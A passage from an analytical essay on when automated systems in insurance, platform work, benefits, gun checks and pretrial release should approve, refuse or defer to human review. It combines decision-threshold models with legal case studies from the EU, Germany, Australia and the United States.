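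On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can also take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in carrying out a whistleblower directive.

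Workers in the other 23 countries generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company until their governments put it into national law. If Karim drove in Berlin, he would have to rely mainly on the GDPR. The platform could then argue that it needed automatic suspensions to perform its contract with him, and that he could ask for a person to review a suspension afterwards.

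## When does an approve-only rule reduce expected harm?

After software scores a case, a bank, platform or insurer can approve it automatically, refuse it automatically, or pay a person to review it. An approve-only rule removes automatic refusal. Whether that reduces harm depends mostly on how much a wrongful refusal hurts the applicant, what a review costs, and how likely the weakest applicants are to qualify.

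### Two thresholds

Let *p* be the probability that a request qualifies, *F* the harm of a wrongful grant, *D* the harm of a wrongful refusal, and *h* the cost of a human review. Assume for now that reviewers never make mistakes.

Automatic approval does harm only if the request doesn't qualify, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Automatic refusal does harm only if the request does qualify, so its expected harm is *p* × *D*. A review does harm *h* either way. Automatic approval is therefore at least as good as review when (1 − *p*) × *F* ≤ *h*, or *p* ≥ 1 − *h*/*F*. Automatic refusal is at least as good as review when *p* × *D* ≤ *h*, or *p* ≤ *h*/*D*.

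Suppose a review costs $50, an unnecessary scan does $1,000 of harm, and refusing a patient who needs the scan does $20,000 of harm. The software should then approve requests with at least a 95 percent chance of qualifying, refuse those with a chance of 0.25 percent or less, and send the rest to review. If some requests reach the 95 percent threshold but even the lowest-scoring group qualifies 2 percent of the time, an approve-only rule is the best policy, because no group's chance of qualifying is low enough to justify automatic refusal.

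If a wrongful refusal causes only $1,000 of harm, the refusal threshold rises to 5 percent and the same low-scoring group falls below it. The table gives the expected harm per request.

| Chance of qualifying | Approve automatically | Review | Refuse automatically, *D* = $20,000 | Refuse automatically, *D* = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | $30 | $50 | $19,400 | $970 |
| 60% | $400 | $50 | $12,000 | $600 |
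| 2% | $980 | $50 | $400 | $20 |

For 1,000 requests in the bottom row, an approve-only rule prevents $350,000 of harm if each wrongful refusal does $20,000 of harm, but wastes $30,000 if each does $1,000.

In this model, *p* is the chance that Ana's scan is justified, not the chance that it will find something. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) describes a patient with chest discomfort whose physician wants a scan to exclude serious causes. The full list of possible diagnoses implies a risk of 5.57 percent, which is enough to justify the scan. A rule that approved imaging only when a serious diagnosis was more likely than not would refuse it. An insurer that used 5.57 percent as *p* would make a similar mistake, because the scan may be almost certain to qualify even though the patient is probably fine.

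### What the rule changes

An insurer that weighed all these harms correctly would not need an approve-only rule, because it would already send the 2 percent group to reviewers. The rule matters when an institution bears only part of the harm it causes. If a wrongful refusal costs the insurer $500 in appeals and complaints, and the patient bears the other $19,500, the insurer's refusal threshold is 10 percent. It would automatically refuse the whole 2 percent group unless the rule prevented it.

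The rule does harm when requests have almost no chance of qualifying. If a request has a 0.1 percent chance, a $50 review prevents only $20 of expected harm, even if *D* is $20,000. Many such requests probably fail on a simple fact, such as expired coverage. State laws that restrict only refusals based on medical necessity still let software deny most of these, so they cost less than a rule covering every refusal.

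### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

The two thresholds come from research on machines that read letters and numbers. In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when such a machine should pass a case on instead of answering. Engineers call this the reject option, but it doesn't mean turning an applicant down. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for yes-or-no questions. If passing a case on is a fifth as bad as an error, the machine should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 80 percent, answer no when it is below 20 percent, and pass on everything in between.

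Chow's rule treats both kinds of error alike. With *F* and *D* both at $1,000, the model above is also symmetrical, with thresholds at 95 and 5 percent. It produces an approve-only system when *D* is so much larger than *F* that the lower threshold falls below every score.

Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, worked out separate thresholds for unequal costs and tested seven sets of costs on diabetes data. In four of them, passing cases on was never worthwhile. The same can happen here if reviews are expensive. Once *h* exceeds *D* × *F* / (*D* + *F*), about $952 in the first example, the best policy is to automatically approve every request with more than about a 4.8 percent chance of qualifying and automatically refuse the rest. An approve-only rule would be hard to justify by expected harm if each review required a day-long hearing.

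In a close parallel from medicine, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) advises physicians to withhold treatment when a disease is unlikely enough, treat without further tests when it is likely enough, and test only in between. A test, like a review, is worth doing only if it might change the decision.

These rules assign a fixed penalty to passing a case on, but people make mistakes too. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, trace the later research on "learning to defer", which takes those mistakes into account. In 2018, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel trained a program to make predictions while learning from experts' past decisions which cases to leave to them. Such a program can learn to keep a difficult case if the experts do even worse on it. Under an approve-only law, however, software must refer every case it would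 refuse, no matter how badly people handle those cases.

### When reviewers make mistakes

If reviewers confirm every refusal the software proposes, review adds *h* to the expected harm without preventing any. For the 2 percent group, expected harm would be $450 per request instead of $400.

Now suppose reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrongful refusals and make no other mistakes. Compared with automatic refusal, the net benefit of a review is *p* × *c* × *D* − *h*. If they catch half, a review in the 2 percent group prevents $200 of harm and costs $50, for a net benefit of $150. Catching one in eight would cover the cost. If *D* is $1,000, however, even a perfect reviewer prevents $20 of harm for $50. So when wrongful refusals are very harmful, the rule can be worth having even if reviewers are fairly careless, but not if they sign every refusal.

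The share of errors that reviewers catch is unlikely to stay fixed. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) models reviewers whose error rates depend on how many cases they have. If their error rates rise with workload, each extra referral makes their review of the other cases less reliable. An insurer could therefore weaken human review by sending too many easy cases to the same reviewers.

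Reviewers can also refuse people who qualify, and this changes the best approval threshold far more than the best refusal threshold. Yu and colleagues add the expected harm of the reviewer's own errors to the cost of a review. If a reviewer is right with probability *a* on every case, the total cost of a review is *h* + (1 − *a*) × (*p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × *F*).

Suppose a reviewer is right 95 percent of the time and a request has a 94 percent chance of qualifying. Automatic approval has an expected harm of $60, compared with $50 for review by a perfect reviewer. But this reviewer would wrongly refuse about 4.7 percent of such requests, which raises the expected harm of a review to $993. With *D* at $20,000, the software should approve any request with at least a 46 percent chance of qualifying, instead of the 95 percent required with a perfect reviewer. The refusal threshold rises only from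 0.25 to about 0.5 percent.

Real reviewers presumably make fewer mistakes on easy requests than on hard ones, so the 46 percent figure is too low. But if wrongful refusals are the main worry and reviewers sometimes make them, the software should still approve more requests by itself. An approve-only rule allows this but doesn't require it, so a company like EviCore could still do more harm by raising its approval cutoff.

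Yu and colleagues tested these ideas on a program that predicts whether the Columbia River is warm enough to endanger migrating salmon. Their main scenario treated a missed warm day as 100 times as bad as having a person review a prediction, and a false alarm as three times as bad. If the reviewer is never wrong, a person should therefore check a prediction of safe water when it has more than a 1 percent chance of being wrong, but a prediction of warm water only when that chance exceeds 33 percent.

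When the loss assigned to a missed warm day was reduced to the equivalent of five reviews, referring doubtful days to a person produced a slightly higher loss than leaving everything to the program. At 100 reviews, referral produced a loss 78 percent lower. But a fully automatic system with a cutoff adjusted for the unequal losses did almost as well, at 0.596 reviews a day against 0.567, and Chow's simpler rule did better than both, at 0.416. For an insurer, the equivalent of the adjusted automatic system would be software that approved everybody with a reasonable chance of qualifying.

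The simulated reviewers in this study improved overall accuracy only if they were right more often than the program on the days it referred, which meant being right about 93 percent of the time. That is a demanding standard, though false alarms and missed warm days count equally toward accuracy.

### The cost of waiting

Review also delays people who qualify. If the delay harms each of them by *w*, the cost of a review rises to *h* + *p* × *w*. If *w* is $200 and the reviewer is again perfect, the approval threshold in the first example falls from 95 percent to about 79 percent. The refusal threshold hardly moves, because very few people in the lowest-scoring group qualify.

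Reducing delay is therefore a good reason to automate approvals, but not refusals. Someone who needs a scan gains little from a faster refusal unless she can use the time saved to appeal or apply elsewhere.

### When the scores are wrong

The thresholds work only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 95 percent of the requests that score 95 percent qualify. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier findings that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probabilities are very inaccurate.

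*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) shows how far off a system's scores can be on difficult questions. When the system released only answers that scored at least 0.90, it was wrong 13.46 percent of the time, and even at 0.95 the error rate exceeded 10 percent. If an insurer's approvals at a 95 percent cutoff were wrong that often, each approval would cause more than $100 of expected harm, twice the cost of a review. Requiring a perfect score, with up to ten rounds of attempts, reduced the error rate to 1.48 percent.

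The refusal threshold is much harder to verify than the approval threshold. If an auditor checks a random sample of low-scoring requests and finds none that qualifies, the sample must contain about 1,200 requests to give 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.25 percent of all such requests qualify. A sample of about 60 automatic approvals with no mistakes would give the same confidence that fewer than 5 percent are wrongful. Yu and colleagues had this problem with their river data, because 1,195 days were too few to estimate a risk of around 1 percent well. An institution that cannot carry out an audit that large has a practical reason to avoid automatic refusals.

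Even a good audit goes out of date when the cases change. When Yu and colleagues tried their program at ten other river stations, it was wrong on between 34 and 83 percent of days. A separate check flagged all these days as unlike the training data and sent them to review. An insurer could use the same precaution for a new treatment or a newly covered group of patients. But an approve-only rule requires review only before refusals, so the insurer would have to add the check for automatic approvals itself.

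Applicants can also make the scores less reliable if they learn which answers lead to approval. Suppose the software approves 1,000 requests from a group in which 97 percent qualify, so 30 approvals are wrongful. If another 50 people who don't qualify give those answers and are approved, 80 of 1,050 approvals are wrongful, or 7.6 percent. The group no longer passes the 95 percent test, although the software hasn't changed.

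Institutions may be slow to notice wrongful refusals in particular, because they often learn the outcome only for people they accepted. A lender sees whether an approved borrower repays but not whether a refused applicant would have. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that testing lending software only on approved applicants misrepresents how accurate and fair it is for all applicants.

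Having people review the rejected cases only partly helps measure the software's performance. A reviewer's decision shows what she thought of the application, not what would have happened after an approval. She may also have relied on something that isn't in the file, as a judge can in a bail hearing. The data may then narrow the software's true performance only to a range, according to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026).

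*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the case where both problems occur together. An institution publishes a model, applicants respond to it, and the institution sees outcomes only for those it accepts. If it retrains the model on those outcomes alone, it learns only about the people its last model approved. Approving a small random sample of low-scoring applicants would provide the missing evidence. In the example, this would cost almost $1,000 per request for the 2 percent group, so a careful second review of a sample would often be more practical.

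### Recent tests of delegation

The recent research closest to approve-only systems is on breast cancer screening. In a "rule-out" system, software clears the mammograms it classifies as healthy and a radiologist reads the rest. A patient is cleared if either one clears her, just as an applicant in an approve-only system is approved if either the software or a person approves.

*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calculates how such software would have changed past readings of 119 images with cancer and 271 without. Radiologists alone had detected 76.3 percent of the cancers and correctly cleared 76.8 percent of the cancer-free images. At the setting that cleared the most images, detection would have fallen to 62.2 percent and correct clearances would have risen to 93.4 percent. At the most cautious setting, both figures would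 have stayed almost the same.

The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining images as before. Mastrianni and colleagues think this is unlikely, because people change their standards when disease becomes more common in the cases they see. Reviewers in an approve-only system might also become stricter once the software has removed the easy approvals.

They also prove that a rule-out system works better when the software and the radiologist agree more about patients with cancer and less about healthy ones. For an approve-only system, the software should recognize the same unqualified applicants as the reviewers do, or it will approve people they would have rejected. But it should doubt different qualified applicants than they do, so that they can approve the ones it misses. A program trained to copy reviewers' past decisions may meet the first condition but fail the second,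 since it would tend to doubt the same people they do.

In cancer screening, however, the dangerous mistake is to clear someone who has cancer, and a rule-out system lets software clear patients without human review. To control this risk, *TRUST* (2026) builds the standard for dismissing a mammogram into the software's training instead of choosing a cutoff afterwards.

Other studies let software decide both high-risk and low-risk cases. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2025) simulated a system for diagnosing heart disease that referred only intermediate cases to a person. When a false alarm was weighted four times as heavily as a review, the best thresholds referred roughly 28 to 43 percent of patients. At 12 times the weight, they referred 60 to 71 percent. The software's confident mistakes still went unreviewed. An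 approve-only rule has a person review such mistakes when they are refusals, but not when they are approvals.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people judged whether statements were true, with and without an AI's estimate. The most accurate policy let the AI decide whenever it was confident that a statement was true or false, and left the rest to people. When participants saw a confident estimate, they gave it too little weight, mostly because they trusted their own information too much, and they were less accurate than the AI alone.

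The experiment counted every error equally, so it is weaker evidence against an approve-only rule than it may appear. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 requests from the 2 percent group, approve 10 of the 20 that qualify, and also approve 90 that don't. They make 100 mistakes, while automatic refusal would make 20. Yet with *D* at $20,000, the review leads to less harm, $340,000 including its own cost, compared with $400,000 for automatic refusal.

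Even so, better software weakens the case for human review. Agarwal and colleagues ran their experiment with GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, and then estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026. In that estimate, the best mix of people and AI was only negligibly more accurate than the newer model alone. As software improves, it should identify more requests that almost certainly don't qualify, and the cost of having people review them will grow. Automatic refusal is worthwhile once 95 percent of the refusals in a group are correct if *D* is $1,000, or 99.75 percent if *D* is $20,000.

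## Does the rule follow the irreversibility of the harm?

A wrongful refusal can lead to a patient's death, while a wrongful approval often costs an insurer only the price of a scan. A simple defense of approve-only rules is that people should decide refusals because wrongful refusals are harder to undo than wrongful approvals. If lawmakers follow this principle, they should reverse the rule wherever wrongful approvals are harder to undo, letting software refuse a request but only a person approve it. They do so for some decisions, but not for gun sales in the United States, where a mistaken approval can be fatal.

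### Three ways a mistake can last

A mistake can be irreversible physically, legally or in practice. It is physically irreversible when no later decision can repair the damage, such as when a patient dies before her insurer approves her treatment. It is legally irreversible when the law stops an institution from changing its decision. It is irreversible in practice when somebody could correct it but nobody does, often because the person it hurt never appeals.

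If a mistake does harm *H*, somebody corrects it with probability *c*, and the correction removes a share *s* of the harm, the expected lasting harm is *H* × (1 − *c* × *s*). The law and people's behavior determine *c*, and the nature of the damage determines *s*. Suppose wrongly refusing a benefit does $1,000 of harm, of which back pay would repair 90 percent. If the agency corrects every such mistake, $100 of harm remains in each case. If it corrects only one in ten, an average of $910 remains. When a refusal kills the applicant, *s* is zero, so the appeals process does not reduce the harm.

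### Few patients appeal

Medicare Advantage has unusually good figures on how often appeals correct denials. In 2024, as noted earlier, 11.5 percent of denials were appealed and 80.7 percent of those appeals were at least partly successful, so appeals fully or partly reversed about 9 percent of all denials. KFF counts 4.1 million full or partial denials that year, which means that appeals reversed roughly 380,000 and patients never appealed about 3.6 million.

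The figures vary a lot between insurers. Patients of Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, appealed 1.6 percent of denials and won 51 percent of those appeals. Appeals therefore reversed less than 1 percent of Kaiser's denials. At CVS Health, patients appealed almost 20 percent of denials.

The newest data come from a federal rule that made insurers post their 2025 figures online by March 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 percent of the denials that patients appealed. This figure leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so it doesn't necessarily mean that appeals became less successful. The rule also doesn't require insurers to report how many denials patients appealed. If patients still appealed 11.5 percent of denials, insurers reversed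 about 8 percent of all denials on appeal in 2025.

A patient who wins an appeal has still lost the time she spent waiting. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that an initial denial delayed care in long-term care hospitals and rehabilitation facilities by an average of five to six days. Those days may matter for someone recovering from a stroke. Many patients also pay a daily charge while they wait in the hospital.

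### Why the overturn rate does not apply to every denial

Patients and doctors choose which denials to appeal, and they probably choose the ones they expect to win. So if insurers reverse 80 percent of the denials that patients appeal, the share of all denials that are wrong may be lower. The US health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, studied requests that 19 insurers received in June 2024 for care after a hospital stay. The last column of the table is the product of the other two.

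| Type of care | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Between 36 and 95 percent of appeals succeeded, depending on the kind of care, but appeals reversed a similar share of all denials for each of the three kinds. Patients may appeal only the clearest mistakes about skilled nursing, but also appeal weaker cases when an insurer refuses a long-term care hospital, where a stay costs much more. Insurers may also make more mistakes about skilled nursing. The table doesn't show which explanation is correct.

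HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that one insurer reversed 14 percent of the rehabilitation denials that patients appealed, while another reversed 86 percent.

A reversal also doesn't prove that the first reviewer made a mistake. The doctor may have left out a document and supplied it on appeal. KFF suggests that insurers may also give in to avoid the next stage. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the insurer's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it cheaper to grant them.

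The independent reviewer rarely sides with patients. The Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals* reports that it overturned 7.1 percent of the denials it reviewed in 2016 and 3 percent in 2022. Insurers had already reversed the denials they found hardest to defend, so the 2022 figure doesn't mean that 97 percent of all denials are correct.

LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* (2026) takes the success of appeals as a sign that initial decisions were often wrong. LeadingAge represents organizations that provide this care, so its members gain from approvals. The Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* says more cautiously that the 95 percent figure "could indicate" a widespread pattern. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned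 Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* concludes only that insurers denied some patients necessary care, and that the denials nobody appealed are a concern. The evidence supports this narrower conclusion, most strongly for naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that handled half of all the skilled nursing requests. NaviHealth denied 14 percent of the requests it handled, compared with 11 percent for insurers that handled requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97 percent of its appealed denials.

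Some people with strong cases never appeal, because they are too ill, don't know they can, or have already gone home. How much this matters depends on the share of unappealed denials that were wrongful, which nobody knows. At the 2024 rates, patients appeal 115 of every 1,000 denials and win about 93 of those appeals. The table is based on the assumption that those 93 denials were wrongful and that the denials upheld on appeal were correct.

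| Wrongful share of the 885 unappealed denials | All wrongful denials | Share that appeals correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 128 | 72% |
| 20% | 270 | 34% |
| 80.7% | 807 | 11.5% |

The top row roughly matches the 13 percent that federal auditors found in 2022. If that rate still holds, appeals correct most wrongful denials, though some of the 93 successes probably reflect missing paperwork. In the bottom row, almost nine in ten wrongful denials stand. Auditing a random sample of unappealed denials would show which row is closest to the truth. HHS OIG recommended that Medicare collect data on individual requests, which would make the audit easier, but Medicare officials did not say whether they agreed.

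Wrongful grants may go uncorrected even more often than wrongful refusals. A patient who gets a scan she didn't need has no reason to appeal, and may never learn that it was unnecessary. Only the institution is likely to look for such mistakes, as Canada's immigration department does with its daily check. Because few people appeal, institutions should check both kinds of decision without waiting for a complaint. But low appeal rates don't by themselves show that refusals are harder to undo.

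### German law protects grants

In German administrative law, a mistaken grant is usually harder to undo than a mistaken refusal. Section 48 of the Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency withdraw an unlawful decision even after the deadline for challenging it has passed. The agency may withdraw a refusal freely, but when it withdraws a benefit, it has to respect the recipient's reliance on the decision.

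An agency may not withdraw a grant of money if the recipient relied on it and her reliance outweighs the public interest in withdrawal. Her reliance usually outweighs that interest if she has spent the money or made plans she can't reasonably reverse. The agency may withdraw other benefits, such as a permit, but must compensate her for losses caused by her justified reliance. A chart for law students in Markard's *Aufhebung von Verwaltungsakten, §§ 48 ff. VwGO* describes withdrawal as "generally impermissible" for payments and possible only with compensation for other benefits. A German teaching text from Mohr Siebeck (2026) still describes a graduated system that protects citizens' reliance on favorable decisions.

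Suppose an agency's software mistakenly approves €4,000 for a homeowner to insulate her roof. She answered every question truthfully and has already paid the builder, so the agency probably can't get the money back. If the software had wrongly refused her, the agency could withdraw the refusal and pay her a year later. If the rule followed what the law lets an agency undo, a person would check the approval before it goes out, and software could handle the refusal.

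The protection does not cover people who got a benefit through bribery, threats or false pretenses, who gave substantially wrong or incomplete information, or who knew that the decision was unlawful. Section 48 also does not guarantee that a wrongly refused homeowner gets her money. If she misses the deadline for a challenge, the agency may still reverse the refusal but generally does not have to.

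The same act generally requires an agency to give reasons for a written refusal, but not for granting a request that affects nobody else's rights. German agencies can therefore give less explanation for favorable decisions, even though these are harder to take back. This makes sense if the main aim is to protect citizens from the state, but much less if it is to put the most care into the decisions that are hardest to undo.

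### An Australian letter that was not a decision

The Federal Court of Australia reached almost the opposite result in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a case about a computer-generated letter. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest.

A tax officer typed some details into a computer template, and the system produced a letter and sent it to Pintarich without the officer having read it. The letter said the tax office would accept A$839,115.43, including interest, by the end of January 2015. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later told him it had made a mistake, and in 2016 it cancelled only a small part of the interest.

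Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They accepted that the letter naturally read as meaning that the payment would settle everything. But they held that a decision to cancel interest required both an outward act and a conclusion that somebody had reached. The officer had not reached a conclusion about the interest, and he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The judges acknowledged that the result might seem unfair, but thought such cases would probably be rare.

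The third judge, Duncan Kerr, doubted that it would stay rare as agencies automated more of their work. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". He compared the automated letter to one that an officer dictates, a typist gets wrong, and the officer signs without checking. An agency would normally have to stand by such a letter. Kerr also pointed out that the bank might not have lent the money without the automated letter. *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018) reports that Australia's highest court refused to hear an appeal.

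Even after this case, Australian agencies may be held to some favorable letters. Pintarich tried to add arguments based on contract and the tax office's promise, but the court held that he had raised them too late. Someone who made those arguments from the start might win. The majority also said that to disown a letter, an agency would usually need evidence that the letter did not reflect a real conclusion.

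The majority's reasoning still creates a problem for approve-only systems. If a decision requires a human conclusion, an automatic approval might not count as a decision, because nobody reaches a conclusion about the easy cases. Legislators can solve this by providing that the computer's decision counts as a particular official's. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells Australian agencies seeking new legislation that they need express legal authority before a computer may make an administrative decision, and that the law must identify a responsible person by position or title.

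The guidance treats grants and refusals alike. It calls for more caution with decisions that require judgment, such as whether to grant a license, than with those based on objective criteria. Australia still has no general law on automated decision-making. Kate Chaney, a member of Parliament, introduced the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) in September, which would create one. The bill responds to Robodebt, a scheme that automated the recovery of benefit debts and that an official inquiry found unlawful.

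Robodebt also shows that money can be hard to take back without harm. An agency can correct an overpayment by demanding it back, but someone who spent the money on rent two years ago may suffer more from the demand than she gained from the payment. And if the agency's software miscalculated the debt, she may have to repay money she was entitled to keep.

### Predictions and actual rules

The table compares what lawmakers usually do with what they would do if they based their rules on how irreversible the harm is. In each case, lawmakers following that principle would have a person make whichever decision, approval or denial, would be harder to undo if it were wrong.

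| Case | Mistake that is harder to undo | Prediction | Usual rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment a patient needs soon | Refusal | Person refuses | Person refuses |
| Risky operation a patient may not need | Grant | Person approves | Software may approve |
| Bill for treatment already given | Neither, by much | Software may do both | Person refuses on medical necessity |
| Benefits that an agency can pay in arrears | Depends on savings | Software may refuse if the gap is short | Varies by agency |
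| Gun purchase | Grant | Person approves | A clear record check is enough |
| Pandemic relief | Often the grant | Person approves | Fast payment with few checks |
| Release before trial | Both | Person decides both | Low scores can lead to release, but a judge detains |

Health insurance fits the hypothesis best, but not completely. The state laws treat an urgent heart examination and a disputed bill alike, and they let software approve a risky operation that the patient doesn't need. A surgeon who has examined the patient still has to agree to perform that operation. But if an insurer refuses to pay for an operation, no surgeon can provide it unless the patient finds the money. This difference justifies legislators' focus on refusals better than irreversibility alone does.

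Whether the harm from wrongly denying benefits can be reversed depends on the applicant. If an agency wrongly refuses a woman $800 a month and pays the arrears three months later, she has lost little if she had savings, but may have lost her apartment if she had none. To base its rule on irreversibility, the agency would have to ask how long each applicant could manage without the money. It would be simpler to keep paying existing recipients until a person had reviewed their cases, and to give new applicants an emergency advance.

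The European rule on platform work also covers harm that can be reversed. A platform can pay a driver for the hours he lost during a mistaken suspension, but the rule still requires a person to make the decision to suspend him, even for a short time.

Canada's visitor visas fit the hypothesis well, because the department leaves security and criminal risks to officers, and those are the cases where wrongly granting a visa could do the most lasting harm.

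### Gun purchases

When someone buys a gun from a licensed American dealer, the dealer usually requests a background check from a federal system called NICS. If the system finds a possible match in its records, staff check whether the record belongs to the buyer and whether it bars the purchase, according to the Department of Justice. They deny the sale only if both are true. A buyer with no match needs no such review. This works like an approve-only rule, even though a wrongful approval could let someone buy a gun and kill with it.

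The deadline also favors the buyer. If the dealer has heard nothing after three business days, federal law allows the sale, although some states make buyers wait longer. Giffords, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, reports in *Promulgate a regulation requiring maintenance of all incomplete background check records* (2020) that NICS could not resolve 261,312 checks in time in 2019. That is not a count of wrongful sales, because many of those buyers were probably allowed to own a gun and some may not have completed the purchase.

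If the FBI later learns that a buyer was barred, it asks the dealer whether the sale went ahead, and refers completed sales to the federal firearms agency, ATF, which is supposed to retrieve the gun. The FBI also audits a sample of its staff's decisions and, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2004), refers any mistaken approvals it finds to ATF. The law therefore treats a wrongful sale as reversible, although retrieving a gun is slow and possibly dangerous, and can't undo a shooting.

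Congress has brought the rule for buyers under 21 slightly closer to what the hypothesis predicts. When one of their purchases needs further investigation, the dealer must wait up to ten business days, as the Department of Justice explains in proposed regulations. But if the investigation is still unfinished after that, the sale may go ahead.

The harm from wrongly refusing a gun sale can also be irreversible, for example if a woman wants a gun because her former husband has threatened her. That is a reason to finish the check quickly, but it does not explain why a check still unfinished after three days should count in the buyer's favor, when almost the same delay in a Medicare Advantage plan counts against the patient. A more likely explanation is that Americans have a constitutional right to own guns, and legislators did not want officials to be able to block a purchase by doing nothing.

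### Pandemic relief and release before trial

In 2020, governments paid emergency relief to businesses and unemployed workers with far fewer checks than usual. Fraudsters applied with invented companies and stolen identities, and much of the money was gone before anybody noticed. The law allowed officials to recover it, since no court would let a thief keep a grant by claiming to have relied on it, but they often could not find the thief or the money.

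Waiting also did damage that later payments could not fully repair, which weakens the case for having a person approve every payment. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 claims for $5,000 each, of which 50 are fraudulent, and it can recover a tenth of what it loses. Paying every claim immediately loses $225,000 to fraud. If careful review stopped all the fraud but delayed payment to the 950 honest claimants by a month, at a cost of $300 each, it would do $285,000 of harm. Immediate payment is better even before counting the reviewers' salaries.

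If 150 claims are fraudulent, immediate payment loses $675,000, while the delay costs honest claimants $255,000. Review is then much better, unless it is very expensive. The payments are equally hard to recover in both examples, so the answer changes because of the number of fraudulent claims. Officials could not have known that number well at the start, but they could have limited the damage by sending a smaller first payment automatically and the rest after a check.

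Decisions about release before trial are harder still, because both mistakes are irreversible. Nobody can give back the month an innocent defendant spent in jail, or undo a violent crime that a released defendant commits. Yet some American courts let staff release people accused of minor offenses when their risk scores are low, without waiting for a judge. If irreversibility were the only test, a judge would have to decide every case.

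Automatically releasing people with low scores may still be sensible. If very few of them would commit a serious crime, release will rarely do lasting harm, while detaining them all until a judge is available would certainly take a day or more from each. Automatic release also reflects the principle that the state must justify holding someone whom no court has convicted. Irreversibility explains why detention requires a judge's order, but not why a score may be enough for release.

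### When software may only block

The hypothesis fits block-only rules, the reverse of approve-only ones, well. When bank software flags a card payment as possible theft, it can hold the payment and text the customer. If the payment is hers, she replies to say so and tries again. A mistaken hold usually delays her by a few minutes, but if the software lets a thief's payment through, he may spend the money before the bank can stop him. A mistaken hold has a high *c* and a high *s* because the customer herself can correct it immediately and the correction removes nearly all the harm.

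Card payments are block-only at just this step, however, because the same software approves most purchases without anyone's confirmation. A hold can also be harmful, since a traveler whose phone has no signal may be unable to pay for a hotel room at midnight.

A quick way to lift a mistaken hold could make automatic suspensions more acceptable on work platforms too. In the earlier example, where a passenger reports a driver as drunk, a rule based on irreversibility would let software suspend the driver for an hour but require a person to extend the suspension. The platform would pay him for the hour if the report was false.

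The case for a block-only rule is strongest when the action would kill someone. A military could let software call off an airstrike when it detects civilians, but require a person to authorize the strike. Commanders can usually order a cancelled strike later, but they can't undo the deaths from a mistaken one. There are exceptions even here, since a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and holding fire would then be the irreversible mistake. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons left room for such cases by calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without requiring a person to approve every shot.

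An American tax rule shows that lawmakers can require a person's approval for reasons other than the irreversibility of the harm. Section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code generally requires a supervisor to approve a tax penalty in writing. The requirement does not apply to certain routine penalties, such as those for filing late, or to any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means." A $1,000 penalty proposed by an examiner therefore needs a supervisor's signature, but the same penalty doesn't need one if a computer calculates it automatically.

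This is close to the reverse of an approve-only rule, since an adverse decision needs less human approval when software makes it. Irreversibility can't explain the difference, because the taxpayer can contest either penalty and the government can refund either one in full. Congress added the approval requirement in 1998 because it worried that examiners would threaten people with penalties to pressure them into settling. A program that only applies a formula doesn't negotiate settlements, but a taxpayer who doesn't realize that the program made a mistake may still pay the $1,000.

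## What else could justify treating refusals differently?

Legislators who restrict automatic refusals may distrust insurers' motives, just as Congress distrusted tax examiners. An insurer saves money when it refuses Ana's scan. Supporters of approve-only rules can also argue that a wrongful refusal is worse than a wrongful approval, or that a refused person needs somebody who can explain the decision and answer for it. Many people also find it degrading to be turned down by a machine.

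### Who gains from a refusal

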